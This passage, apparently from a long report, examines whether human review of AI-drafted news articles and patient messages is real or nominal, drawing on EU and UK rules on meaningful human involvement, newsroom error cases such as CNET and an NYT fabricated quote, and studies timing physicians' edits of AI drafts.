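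The unions' objection is still reasonable. A minister could make use of a file that shows who approved a story about them, when, and after which changes. A log of sources would be worse, because it could expose confidential ones. Newsrooms could keep the records private unless an independent press council had reason to ask for them, but the code doesn't require that either.

Vendors have started to sell records anyway. Labrador CMS, which makes publishing software, offers to log every edit a journalist makes to an AI draft and advertises the log as an "audit trail" for the exemption. But edits are poor evidence of checking, since an editor may check a draft carefully and change nothing, or polish the style without opening a source. A newsroom that relied on such a log might even encourage editors to make needless changes.

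### How data-protection law treats a rubber stamp

Data-protection regulators have been trying for longer to stop nominal sign-off from counting as human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone a loan. A company can avoid the restriction by having a person take part in the decision, so it has an incentive to add someone who merely clicks "approve".

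In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data-protection regulator, summarised what British and European regulators required of people reviewing an automated system's recommendations. Their involvement had to be active rather than token, they needed the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, and they had to weigh it against all the available data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, the law may treat the decisions as solely automated.

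Britain has since relaxed its restrictions on automated decisions. New Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on February 5, 2026, and moved the law from a general prohibition towards permission with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. But the statute itself now contains the test for human involvement, and counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

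For human involvement to be meaningful, the regulator's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), requires the reviewer to understand the system's limitations, consider the relevant data and have the discretion to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot-checks are not enough, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still listed the guidance as "forthcoming".

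In recruitment, an employer can easily fail this test while believing it has passed. Most employers the ICO spoke to for *Meaningful human involvement* thought that their software only supported hiring decisions, because a manager reviewed the scores and chose the candidates, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In the report's case study, the software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all of them but reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The red candidates have received solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button to reject them.

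The same reasoning would be useful in a newsroom. An editor who carefully checks AI drafts about court cases but approves the sports briefs with little or no checking has reviewed only the court stories. A policy that describes the editor's work in general terms would hide that difference from readers.

The two areas of law protect different things, which partly explains why only the one covering hiring requires records. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection and can contest it, and the stakes may be high. A reader of an unlabelled article may never learn that AI wrote it. But publishers can argue that having to keep records threatens the freedom of the press, an argument few employers can make.

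Regulators have rarely applied even the stricter test in major penalty cases. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated suspensions of drivers. It found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not have to decide whether a reviewer was a rubber stamp, the French regulator CNIL explains in *Automated decisions*. Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch regulator had already addressed rubber-stamping in a 2025 draft, which wanted reviewers to have real power to overrule an algorithm and to use that power when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

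### Does the exemption invite nominal sign-off?

The case against the EU's exemption is that it rewards a claim that is easy to make and that hardly anyone can test. A publisher with an unchecked AI draft can pay for a real review, publish with a label, or falsely claim that someone reviewed it. If a label puts readers off, the false claim is the cheapest option until someone finds out.

Penalties can change that calculation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. Suppose a small publisher with a turnover of €2 million puts out 1,000 AI-drafted articles a year, and a real review costs €30 more per article than a glance. Skipping the reviews saves €30,000 a year. The largest possible fine is €60,000, so the fine alone would justify the reviews only if the publisher had at least a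 50% chance each year of getting caught and paying the maximum.

A publisher with a turnover of €1 billion and 50,000 such articles would save €1.5 million by skipping the check and risk €30 million, so a 5% chance of losing that amount would cancel the saving. These figures are invented, but the rule for small companies is real. Small sites with few staff may be the most tempted to skip the check.

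The exemption may also make problems harder to detect. CNET's notices showed which articles came from its tool, so Futurism could examine them. If CNET's claim of human review had allowed it to omit the notices, critics would have had to guess which of its thousands of stories to check. Any affected person can complain to the authorities under the AI Act, but they first have to suspect a problem. *AI-generated journalism* raised a broader worry before the guidelines existed, arguing that Article 50 risked doing too little to protect news readers from manipulation.

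Defenders of the exemption can reply that publishers already have good reasons to check. Whoever holds editorial responsibility can be sued over a false accusation, whether a person or a machine drafted it. A newsroom that publishes AI-generated mistakes also risks its reputation, as the Columbia Journalism Review points out. Labeling every AI-assisted article, however carefully it was checked, would give newsrooms less reason to pay for checking.

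These pressures work better for some errors than for others. A person falsely accused of fraud in an article will notice and has a reason to hire a lawyer. A borrower who overestimates the interest on a car loan will probably never trace the mistake to an explainer, and no single reader loses enough to sue. Pressure on its reputation did lead CNET to correct its articles and pause the tool, but only after two months and because outsiders checked the articles.

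CNET also promised human review long before the EU offered any legal reward for such a promise, so publishers evidently have commercial reasons to claim it. Removing the exemption would therefore not stop nominal sign-off. The exemption gives publishers another reason, and so does the European Media Freedom Act, which lets media companies declare to very large online platforms that they don't publish AI-generated content without human review. The declaration helps them qualify for advance notice before a platform restricts their content. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* observes that such a declaration in effect claims the labelling exemption too.

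A modest reform would keep the exemption but make it riskier to claim human review falsely. For instance, a press council could pick a few exempted articles at random each year and ask the newsrooms to show how they had checked them. Publishers couldn't know in advance which articles would be picked, and the council wouldn't need a file on every story.

### Who takes the blame

Naming the reviewer gives that person a reason to be careful, but it also gives the company someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame when a technological system fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident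 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though their instruments had been misleading.

After correcting its compound-interest explainer, CNET told Vice that it was looking for other inaccuracies in its AI-assisted articles, "as humans make mistakes, too". The statement came unsigned from a general press address. CNET had just changed its bylines so that readers could see which editor had reviewed each article, and Vice concluded that the company seemed to be shifting the blame onto that editor.

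Elish's idea fits some of the facts. CNET's owner had reportedly known that the tool produced plausible falsehoods, and managers decided to publish the drafts. As far as anyone knows, the editors who received them had no say in that decision. But CNET's reply used "mistakes" to mean the errors that got through editing, which shifts attention from the tool to the person who checked its work.

In other respects, the case for calling the editor a crumple zone is weaker. The operators at Three Mile Island faced an emergency with confusing instruments, whereas a short check would have exposed the car-loan error. If the editors had enough time for one, which nobody has established, they deserve some of the blame. "Humans" could also refer to the managers. Most of the blame went to the company, and Vice thought the editor was probably the least at fault of the people involved, so if CNET meant the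 editor to take the blame, the plan mostly failed.

The EU's rule lets a company hold editorial responsibility and publish its own contact details, so a publisher does not have to expose an individual editor. That is fairer to an editor with 40 drafts to approve by the evening, but it also gives the editor less personal reason to refuse them. It is therefore more important that the company faces a real risk when it claims reviews that nobody had time to do.

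### Publishing without a statement

A publisher can also decide not to tell readers anything. On August 24, 2026, the Wall Street Journal's opinion section published an article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller that criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Readers suspected that AI had written it, and some ran it through detection software. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Druckenmiller confirmed he had used AI, said he now uses it for everything he writes, and compared it to a calculator. "My name is on the piece," he said. "It's my message."

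The section's editor, Paul Gigot, defended publishing the article without a disclosure. He called AI a "fact of modern life" and argued that what mattered was whether the article reflected the writer's "genuine opinion". This is almost the reverse of The A.V. Club's policy, which would have ruled out Druckenmiller's article however accurate it was.

Gigot's position makes sense for opinions. Public figures have long put their names to articles that assistants drafted, and readers mainly want to know whether Druckenmiller really holds this view of Bessent, which he can confirm. The calculator comparison is less convincing, because a calculator uses only the figures the writer enters, while a language model may add a number or a quotation that the writer never looked up.

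A sincere opinion can rest on a false fact, so an editor has to check the factual claims in such an article separately. The EU's exemption reflects this by requiring more than sincerity. An article about the management of the Treasury is plainly a matter of public interest, and it would need a label unless it had been through a substantive edit that included fact-checking. Like the Journal's readers, European readers of an unlabelled article would be unable to tell from the page whether that edit had taken place.

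## How other newsrooms have reviewed AI-written text since CNET

Newsrooms seldom let outsiders watch them check AI text, so most of the evidence comes from failures that somebody noticed. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of these failures, *AI in journalism*, for the British trade publication Press Gazette, going back to CNET in January 2023. The cases are easier to compare if we look at what the model wrote, who had to check it, whether that person had the sources, and how many items each checker handled.

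| Newsroom | What the AI wrote | Who had to check it | Did the checker have the sources? | Items per checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankrate, 2023 | Articles about local housing markets | Bankrate's staff | Only an outdated dataset, by its own account | Not reported |
| Chicago Sun-Times, 2025 | A summer reading list | The freelancer who compiled it, his client and the paper | No, but a catalogue search would have been enough | One list |
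| New York Times, 2026 | A summary of a politician's views | The reporter | Not in the AI's answer | One quotation |
| Daily Beast, 2026 | 150-word news briefs | Not reported | Probably, in the stories it summarized | Not reported |
| Quartz, 2026 | Mostly rewrites of other outlets' stories | Apparently the reporter in the byline | Probably, in the original stories | At least 52 a day |
| Cleveland Plain Dealer, 2026 | Articles based on reporters' notes | The reporter and a rewrite specialist | Yes | Not reported |

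### When nobody checks

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that recommended books that don't exist. It came from King Features, a Hearst company that supplies ready-made material to newspapers. A freelance journalist, Marco Buscaglia, had used an AI agent to compile it.

Buscaglia later said the error was his. In its statement, as Tobitt quotes it, King Features said it had a strict policy against creating content with AI and that Buscaglia hadn't disclosed using it, but didn't mention anyone checking the titles. The Sun-Times admitted that it published the supplement "without review from our editorial team". The Inquirer's editor called the use of AI a serious breach of the paper's policies and promised to look at better vetting.

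The newspapers apparently relied on King Features, which relied on its freelancer, who relied on the tool. Nobody looked up the titles, which takes about a minute per book. The Sun-Times now requires licensed material to meet its own editorial standards. That should help if it means someone at the paper reads the supplements.

A newsroom can also skip a check that its own rules require. The Danish newspaper Politiken has an AI tool that drafts fact boxes from its archive, and a person must approve each one. In May 2025 the paper published a fact box that got an author's prizes and books wrong. Someone had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, and the editor-in-chief said nobody had fact-checked the result. Nothing at Politiken seems to have blocked the unchecked box, whereas Der Spiegel holds an article until any objection is resolved.

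In June 2025 the broadcaster VRT found that the Belgian publisher Ventures Media had credited articles on its websites for Elle and other magazines to journalists who seemed not to exist. The company removed the invented names, and the articles later carried a line saying that the editorial team had "reviewed and edited" the AI content. But one of the company's executives told VRT that the articles were part of a technical test and "have not been editorially reviewed", so the line was false unless editors reviewed them later.

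### When the check doesn't reach the source

Bankrate, CNET's sister site, stopped publishing AI articles in January 2023 and resumed later that year. Techdirt's *‘AI’ Journalism Continues To Be A Lazy, Error-Prone Mess* reports that the new articles gave wrong median incomes and home prices for the places they described. Techdirt quotes a critic who found the mistakes with "a basic examination" and was surprised that the staff hadn't, given the scrutiny the company was under. Bankrate deleted the article it was asked about and blamed an outdated dataset.

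If that explanation is right, the AI may have copied the figures correctly, and an editor who compared the draft with the dataset would have approved them. To catch the problem, the editor would have had to check how old the data was or look up a few figures in a current source. Bankrate's owner, Red Ventures, had planned for an expert review board to fact-check every AI article, but Techdirt doesn't mention whether the board saw these.

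On April 14, 2026, The New York Times published a false quotation from the Canadian opposition leader, Pierre Poilievre, after an AI tool summarized his views and presented the summary as his own words. In the article, by the paper's Canada bureau chief, Poilievre appeared to call politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" and tell them to resign their seats. The article attributed the words to a speech he gave in March. It also ran in print, on page A7, according to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*.

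Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* suggests that a reader caught the error, replying to the reporter's Bluesky post the day after publication. The Times corrected the article on May 1, more than two weeks later. In an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the Times said that the reporter should have checked what the AI tool returned. It didn't say there whether an editor had asked where the quotation came from.

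The missing step was to compare the quotation with a recording or transcript of the speech. Der Spiegel's checkers ask writers for this material. An editor at the Times would have had little reason to suspect the quotation, because it was in an experienced reporter's article and sounded like something an opposition leader might say.

The AI's text was used as research in this case, not as a draft of the article, so a rule that an editor must review every AI draft might not have applied. The same thing happened to a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, who pasted a blog post into ChatGPT and ended up publishing paraphrases as the blogger's own words. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland, relied on AI summaries of reports for his blog about journalism. The Dutch newspaper NRC found quotations it couldn't verify in 15 of his 53 posts.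 Ars Technica has since banned staff from using AI to extract or summarize anything they attribute to a named source, which addresses the problem before an editor sees the article.

The Daily Beast tried AI on a much simpler task, writing "cheats", which are 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the trial's guardrails. Summaries this short are among the easiest AI texts to check, because an editor can compare one with the original story in a few minutes. Either nobody made that comparison, someone made it and missed the error, or the original story was also wrong.

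McClatchy, a newspaper chain, uses an AI tool to rewrite its journalists' stories for different audiences. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that the company told staff the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". The Sacramento Bee then published a rewrite of a story about sexual assault allegations, and the rewrite contained an error. An editor who believed the company's description would have had no reason to compare the rewrite with the original.

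AI rewriting can also add other people's work to an article. In January 2026 the Times published a book review by a freelancer whose AI tool had added passages resembling a Guardian review of the same novel. He said he had missed them, and a reader told the paper. An AI company launched 11 local news sites under the name Nota News for communities with little coverage, and the sites copied the work of local journalists, according to *An AI company set out to fix news deserts*. Fact-checking such articles would not reveal the copying and might even make them look better, since the facts came from a real reporter.

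### Fifty stories a day at Quartz

Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one reporter who relies heavily on AI now produces nearly all the daily website stories at Quartz, a business site. On October 8, 2026, at least 52 articles carried the reporter's byline, on subjects including stock prices, cybersecurity, drug research and the best dog breeds for children. Waugh estimates the daily output at about 20,000 words and says most of the articles are rewrites from other sources.

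At 52 articles in an eight-hour day, the reporter has just over nine minutes to choose each story, prompt the AI, check the draft and publish it. The articles average about 385 words, which take a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute, so there might be five minutes left for checking.

Five minutes could be enough to compare the names and figures in a short rewrite with the original article, but would rarely be enough to find out whether the original was right. At Bay City News, an editor needed about ten minutes to check technical claims in briefs of under 250 words. Reporters at Bergens Tidende check AI summaries in a minute or two, but they have just written the stories being summarized.

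These numbers cover only what one person could do in a day. The reporter may work longer hours, or other people may check the articles without being credited. Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, writes that he doesn't know enough about the site's internal editorial processes to judge its strategy, and that the volume of articles is little evidence of their accuracy. He adds that detection software classed two of three articles as entirely AI-generated and the third as mostly so. Quartz left very little time for review, but neither Hobson nor Waugh reports a count of factual errors, so it is not yet a documented case of failed review.

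Leftover chatbot text is better evidence that nobody reread an article, because anyone who had would probably have deleted it. In September 2026 Futurism reported on Brown Brothers Media, a network that had laid off dozens of writers and published a huge number of AI-generated articles. One article on its site Space Daily began with the chatbot's statement that it had "all the verified sources" and was about to write the article. The network told Futurism that human editors are now responsible for reviewing and approving its articles.

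Similar fragments have appeared in The Telegraph and Marie Claire Australia, both established publications. A leftover sentence shows that nobody read the final version carefully before it was published. A reporter could still have checked the facts in an earlier draft, then pasted in a last AI edit without rereading it, but any new factual errors from that edit would have been published too.

Other publishers also want more work from each editor. The Independent says editors using its AI tools are six times more "economically productive" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive*). This could refer to revenue as easily as to the number of articles, so it doesn't show how long an editor spends on each article. If it means six times as many articles in the same hours, an editor who used to spend an hour on each would have ten minutes.

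Some publishers use AI to fact-check articles as well as write them. The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes five such outlets in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy, which also use AI for research. These outlets can publish as many articles as they like unless a person has to approve each one.

### Cleveland's rewrite desk

CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes one of the more promising arrangements, at the Cleveland Plain Dealer and its website, Cleveland.com. A reporter gathers the facts and gives notes to Joshua Newman, the paper's "AI rewrite specialist", who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. Newman and the reporter then both check the draft, including the quotations, which staff say the AI is most likely to get wrong.

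The desk began working on stories in mid-January 2026. Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees it, said reporters were publishing as many stories a week as before but had gained a day for reporting. She said one reporter spent the time at farmers' kitchen tables, asking about a proposed land deal. The newsroom's editor, Chris Quinn, says the aim isn't to publish more or employ fewer people. If so, the newsroom is using the time it saves for reporting instead of giving each checker more drafts.

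Atassi also told CJR that errors come up sometimes but that none had been published. This is more believable than it would have been at CNET, because the reporter attended the meeting or did the interview, has the notes, and can recognize an invented quotation. The advantage is smaller when a reporter only forwards a press release or a meeting transcript, which also happens, because the reporter may then know little more about the subject than an editor would.

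But this is the newsroom's own account, and it covered about six weeks. An error that got past both the reporter and Newman would go uncounted until a reader or a source complained. CNET's explainers were online for about two months before outsiders found the errors, and until then CNET could have said the same thing. Cleveland hasn't published an independent audit, a count of the errors it caught, or the number of drafts Newman handles in a day.

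Most critics have raised concerns other than accuracy. Phil Lewis, an editor at HuffPost, wrote that an editor who wants to take writing off reporters' workloads should resign. His objection may also matter for accuracy, because reporters often discover gaps in their notes when they write the story. The American Press Institute praised Quinn's openness but complained that he hadn't explained how AI improves the journalism. A news report in the AI Incident Database cites industry experts who said that having AI write entire articles takes the paper into mostly uncharted territory.

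The paper is also less open with readers of individual articles than Quinn's public letters suggest. Most AI-written stories carry only the reporter's name, and Quinn compares the AI to Microsoft Excel, which nobody discloses using. The byline is readers' only sign that a reporter stands behind the facts, and in September 2026 it was wrong at least once. Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter, complained that a story had appeared under her name while she was on her honeymoon, and that she "did not write or review a word of it". Cleveland.com said it had added her name in error, and credited the story instead to its Express Desk, which uses AI. Nobody has shown that the story's facts were wrong.

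### How much published news AI writes

Tobitt's list has just over 30 entries. It helps identify which steps fail, and the cases above suggest that comparing the text with its source is often one of them. The list can't be used to estimate how often AI text goes wrong, because it leaves out the AI-assisted articles that drew no complaints.

The list also depends on who notices the mistakes. Authors recognize mistakes about their own books, and a politician's staff can recognize words he never said. People are less likely to write in about a wrong median house price. Tobitt asks readers to send in cases she missed, and she is more likely to hear about mistakes at famous newspapers than at a small weekly.

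That matters because small papers seem to publish more AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* used detection software from the company Pangram on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025. The software labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and about 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a print circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. By topic, it was highest for weather stories, at 28%. Some of the study's authors work for Pangram, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

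False alarms are unlikely to explain the 9%. When the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles published before ChatGPT came out, it flagged only five. GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with Pangram on 88% of a set of 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI-generated. GPTZero flagged fewer articles overall and classed 108 of those 500 as human.

More recent figures are hard to interpret. The study's website, AI News Audit (2025), added articles up to June 2026 and reanalysed everything with newer software, but the update gives no new overall share. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on 1,000 news articles published after the latest models came out, and Pangram labelled 812 of them human. They used the set to compare detectors, so the other 188 aren't an estimate of how much news AI writes. *From Perceptions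 To Evidence* (2026) estimates that language models rewrote or revised about 2.5% of articles at three news outlets in Turkey between 2023 and early 2026. A detector that wrongly flagged one human article in 40 would produce the same figure even if none of the articles contained AI text.

The American study is more relevant to review because the researchers also checked some articles for accuracy. They read 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human, and found at least one false or invented claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the others. One article said 52% of American women are on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, when the figure is 19%. Another quoted remarks from a Board of Commissioners meeting that weren't in the transcript. In an article about its own history, The Advocate-Messenger said it prints five days a week instead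 of two, an error anyone who worked there could have corrected.

This is a better comparison than CNET's audit allowed because the same researchers checked both kinds of article, but it is still rough. With only 100 AI-labelled articles, the true share with errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 51%. AI text is also more common at small papers and on certain subjects, so some of the gap may reflect thinner editing or harder topics. The researchers found errors in 5% of human articles, while news sources in Maier's study reported errors in 48%, so the researchers probably missed many errors that only someone involved in the story would notice. They may have missed such errors in the AI articles too.

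Nobody knows how many of these articles an editor reviewed. The published version of *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports AI disclosures in only five of the 100 AI-flagged articles checked for them. The errors show that any review of the articles containing them was inadequate, but as with CNET, nobody can calculate what share of errors reviewers caught.

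The study suggests that Tobitt's tracker, which covers the whole world and nearly four years, picks up very few flawed articles. Pangram labelled about 9,800 of the study's 186,507 articles AI-generated. If 41% of those contain a false claim, that comes to about 4,000 flawed articles in three months, from a sample of American papers alone. By the same calculation, about 8,500 of the human-labelled articles would also contain a false claim. That total is twice as high only because there were 17 times as many human-labelled articles.

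## Doctors who sign messages and notes drafted by AI

Doctors who use AI drafts to answer patients' online messages do work much like that of CNET's editors. A model writes the reply, the doctor checks it between other tasks, and the patient receives it under the doctor's name. Hospitals can study this work more closely than newsrooms do, because their record systems store the draft, the final reply and the time of each click.

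### How a drafted reply reaches a patient

American patients can write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that message volume rose 157% with the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high. More than 100 health systems were using AI to help with these messages by 2025, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

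UC San Diego Health was among the first health systems to use AI to draft replies to patients' messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes the system. When a patient asks about a refill, a test result or paperwork, or sends a general question, a model drafts a reply, usually within a minute. The physician sees the message and the draft together, and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

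By default, the reply ends with a line saying that part of it was generated automatically and that the named physician "reviewed and edited" it. One of the AI drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce already includes this line before the physician has made any changes. A physician who forgets to delete the line and sends such a draft unchanged therefore sends a false statement that they edited it.

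### A test with four faulty drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch the errors in such drafts. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited them as they saw fit.

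Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. On average, a physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit log like the one Labrador CMS sells to publishers would have recorded their changes as evidence of review.

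In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. At least 14 of the 15 who considered them safe had missed an error. Biro and colleagues suggest that automation bias played a part, and that the physicians may have become less attentive because most drafts were fine, but the study didn't test these explanations.

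The study is small, and four errors are too few to represent everything that can go wrong in a draft. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, or more careful because researchers would see their answers. Doctors can also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without a draft, and since all the physicians in the study worked from drafts, nobody knows how many would have made the same mistakes on their own.

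An experiment in India did include doctors working without AI. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. Other surgeons, who didn't know which answers had started as AI drafts, rated those answers as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, so they left a lot out.

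These were general questions that a model can answer well without knowing the patient, whereas the two most dangerous errors in Biro's test concerned one patient's symptoms. The surgeons still let through some advice they disagreed with. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left the draft's advice of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

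Doctors also approve many messages drafted by people. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version of the medical model AMIE in simulated consultations. Supervising physicians saw no clinically significant reason to edit 55% of the AI's messages to patients, compared with 58% of messages by other primary care physicians.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that a physician reviewed 100 real drafts from Stanford's system and found at least one error in 57 of them. The share among all drafts is probably lower, because the researchers chose to include many that error-checking software had flagged. Most of these errors may not be dangerous. Hu and colleagues summarize a simulated study of cancer patients' messages in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk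 of severe harm or death.

### Measuring how much a doctor would have to edit

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the "editing load" of AI drafts, meaning the work it would take to turn a draft into the reply a clinician would have written. A language model trained for the task searches the draft for content matching each sentence of a clinician's own reply to the same message. The clinician would have to add whatever the draft lacks and delete whatever has no match in their reply.

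Precision is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The score, edit-F1, is their harmonic mean:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the doctor's own reply has four, two of which are also in the draft. Precision is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 and recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, so edit-F1 is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29. An ordinary average would be 0.35. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, so a model can't get a high score just by writing a long draft that covers everything.

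The table gives average scores on 100 partly synthetic messages. The local models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, so patient data stays on site.

| Who or what wrote the draft | Precision | Recall | Edit-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three local models, minimal instructions | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| The same three, with the best training method | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS, minimal instructions | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
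| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, minimal instructions | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told which themes to cover | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Another clinician | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

On 300 real messages, the local models did worse, scoring 0.10 with minimal instructions and 0.14 after training.

The last row of the table comes from 40 messages that three clinicians each answered. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it scored 0.24, slightly below the best commercial models. Doctors answer the same message in very different ways, so a score of 0.26 doesn't necessarily mean a draft is bad. To score close to 1, a model would have to learn how a particular doctor writes.

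Gemini's drafts contained more of what the clinician wanted than a colleague's reply did (43% compared with 25%), but also more to delete. Edit-F1 gives additions and deletions equal weight, although cutting a sentence usually takes less time than writing one. The score may therefore overstate the work needed to edit a long but thorough draft.

When the local models were given minimal instructions, 2% of their drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. One patient, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux, complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Someone editing the advice about diet might never think to ask about pregnancy.

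Seegmiller and colleagues compared texts and didn't time anyone. They interpret the best scores as a reduction of 25% to 26% in the edits a clinician would have to make. Some reports presented the study's results as evidence of lost time. Dartmouth's own announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, says physicians may spend more time editing replies than they would need to write them. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, writes that the drafts "often create more editing work than they save".

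Both articles also mention 146,000 conversations, but the researchers used about 144,000 of them for training and scored the drafts on a few hundred messages. No doctor edited the drafts as part of their work, because the hospital system didn't allow the models to be used on live messages.

Dartmouth says the team has yet to study editing time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that AI drafts will help substantially only when doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content.

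### What hospitals found when they timed doctors

Hospitals that have timed doctors using AI drafts have mostly found little change in the time spent. At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 10,679 replies from 52 physicians who volunteered to try the drafts and 70 who worked without them. Access to drafts increased reading time by about 22%, or about five seconds for a typical message. Replies became 18% longer, but writing time didn't change significantly.

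*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital. The clinicians started with the draft 58% of the time but often deleted nearly all of it. Only a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft. The table shows the median times in seconds. The total differs from the sum of the other two columns because medians don't add up exactly.

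| How the clinician replied | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started with the draft and kept some of it | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| Started with the draft and discarded nearly all of it | 54 | 100 | 171 |

A usable draft saved 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds of reading, and the difference in total time could easily be chance. In the earlier time formula, the added checking time offset the drafting time saved. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the three rows may also cover different kinds of messages.

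These timings leave out the drafts written for messages that staff never answer. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that software at a New York health system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. Staff used only 19% of the drafts, but the drafts still shortened the time to a reply by about 7%.

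Sharma's surgeons saved much more time, taking 28 seconds per answer when they had a draft to edit and 52 when they wrote from scratch. Nearly all of that saving came from accepting drafts as they were, since the surgeons left 76% of them unedited and took 50 seconds on the ones they edited, about as long as writing from scratch. The unedited answers must have taken about 21 seconds each. The drafts were around 60 words long, which takes 15 seconds to read, so the surgeons had about six seconds left to read the question and consider whether the answer was right.

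Clinicians seem to send drafts unedited less often in real inboxes than in the simulation. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Biro's physicians had to review a draft for every message, while a doctor at work can ignore a poor draft and write a reply from scratch. The share of faulty drafts that reach patients may therefore be well below the share that got through in the simulation. However, none of these pilots measured how many errors remained in the drafts that clinicians sent.

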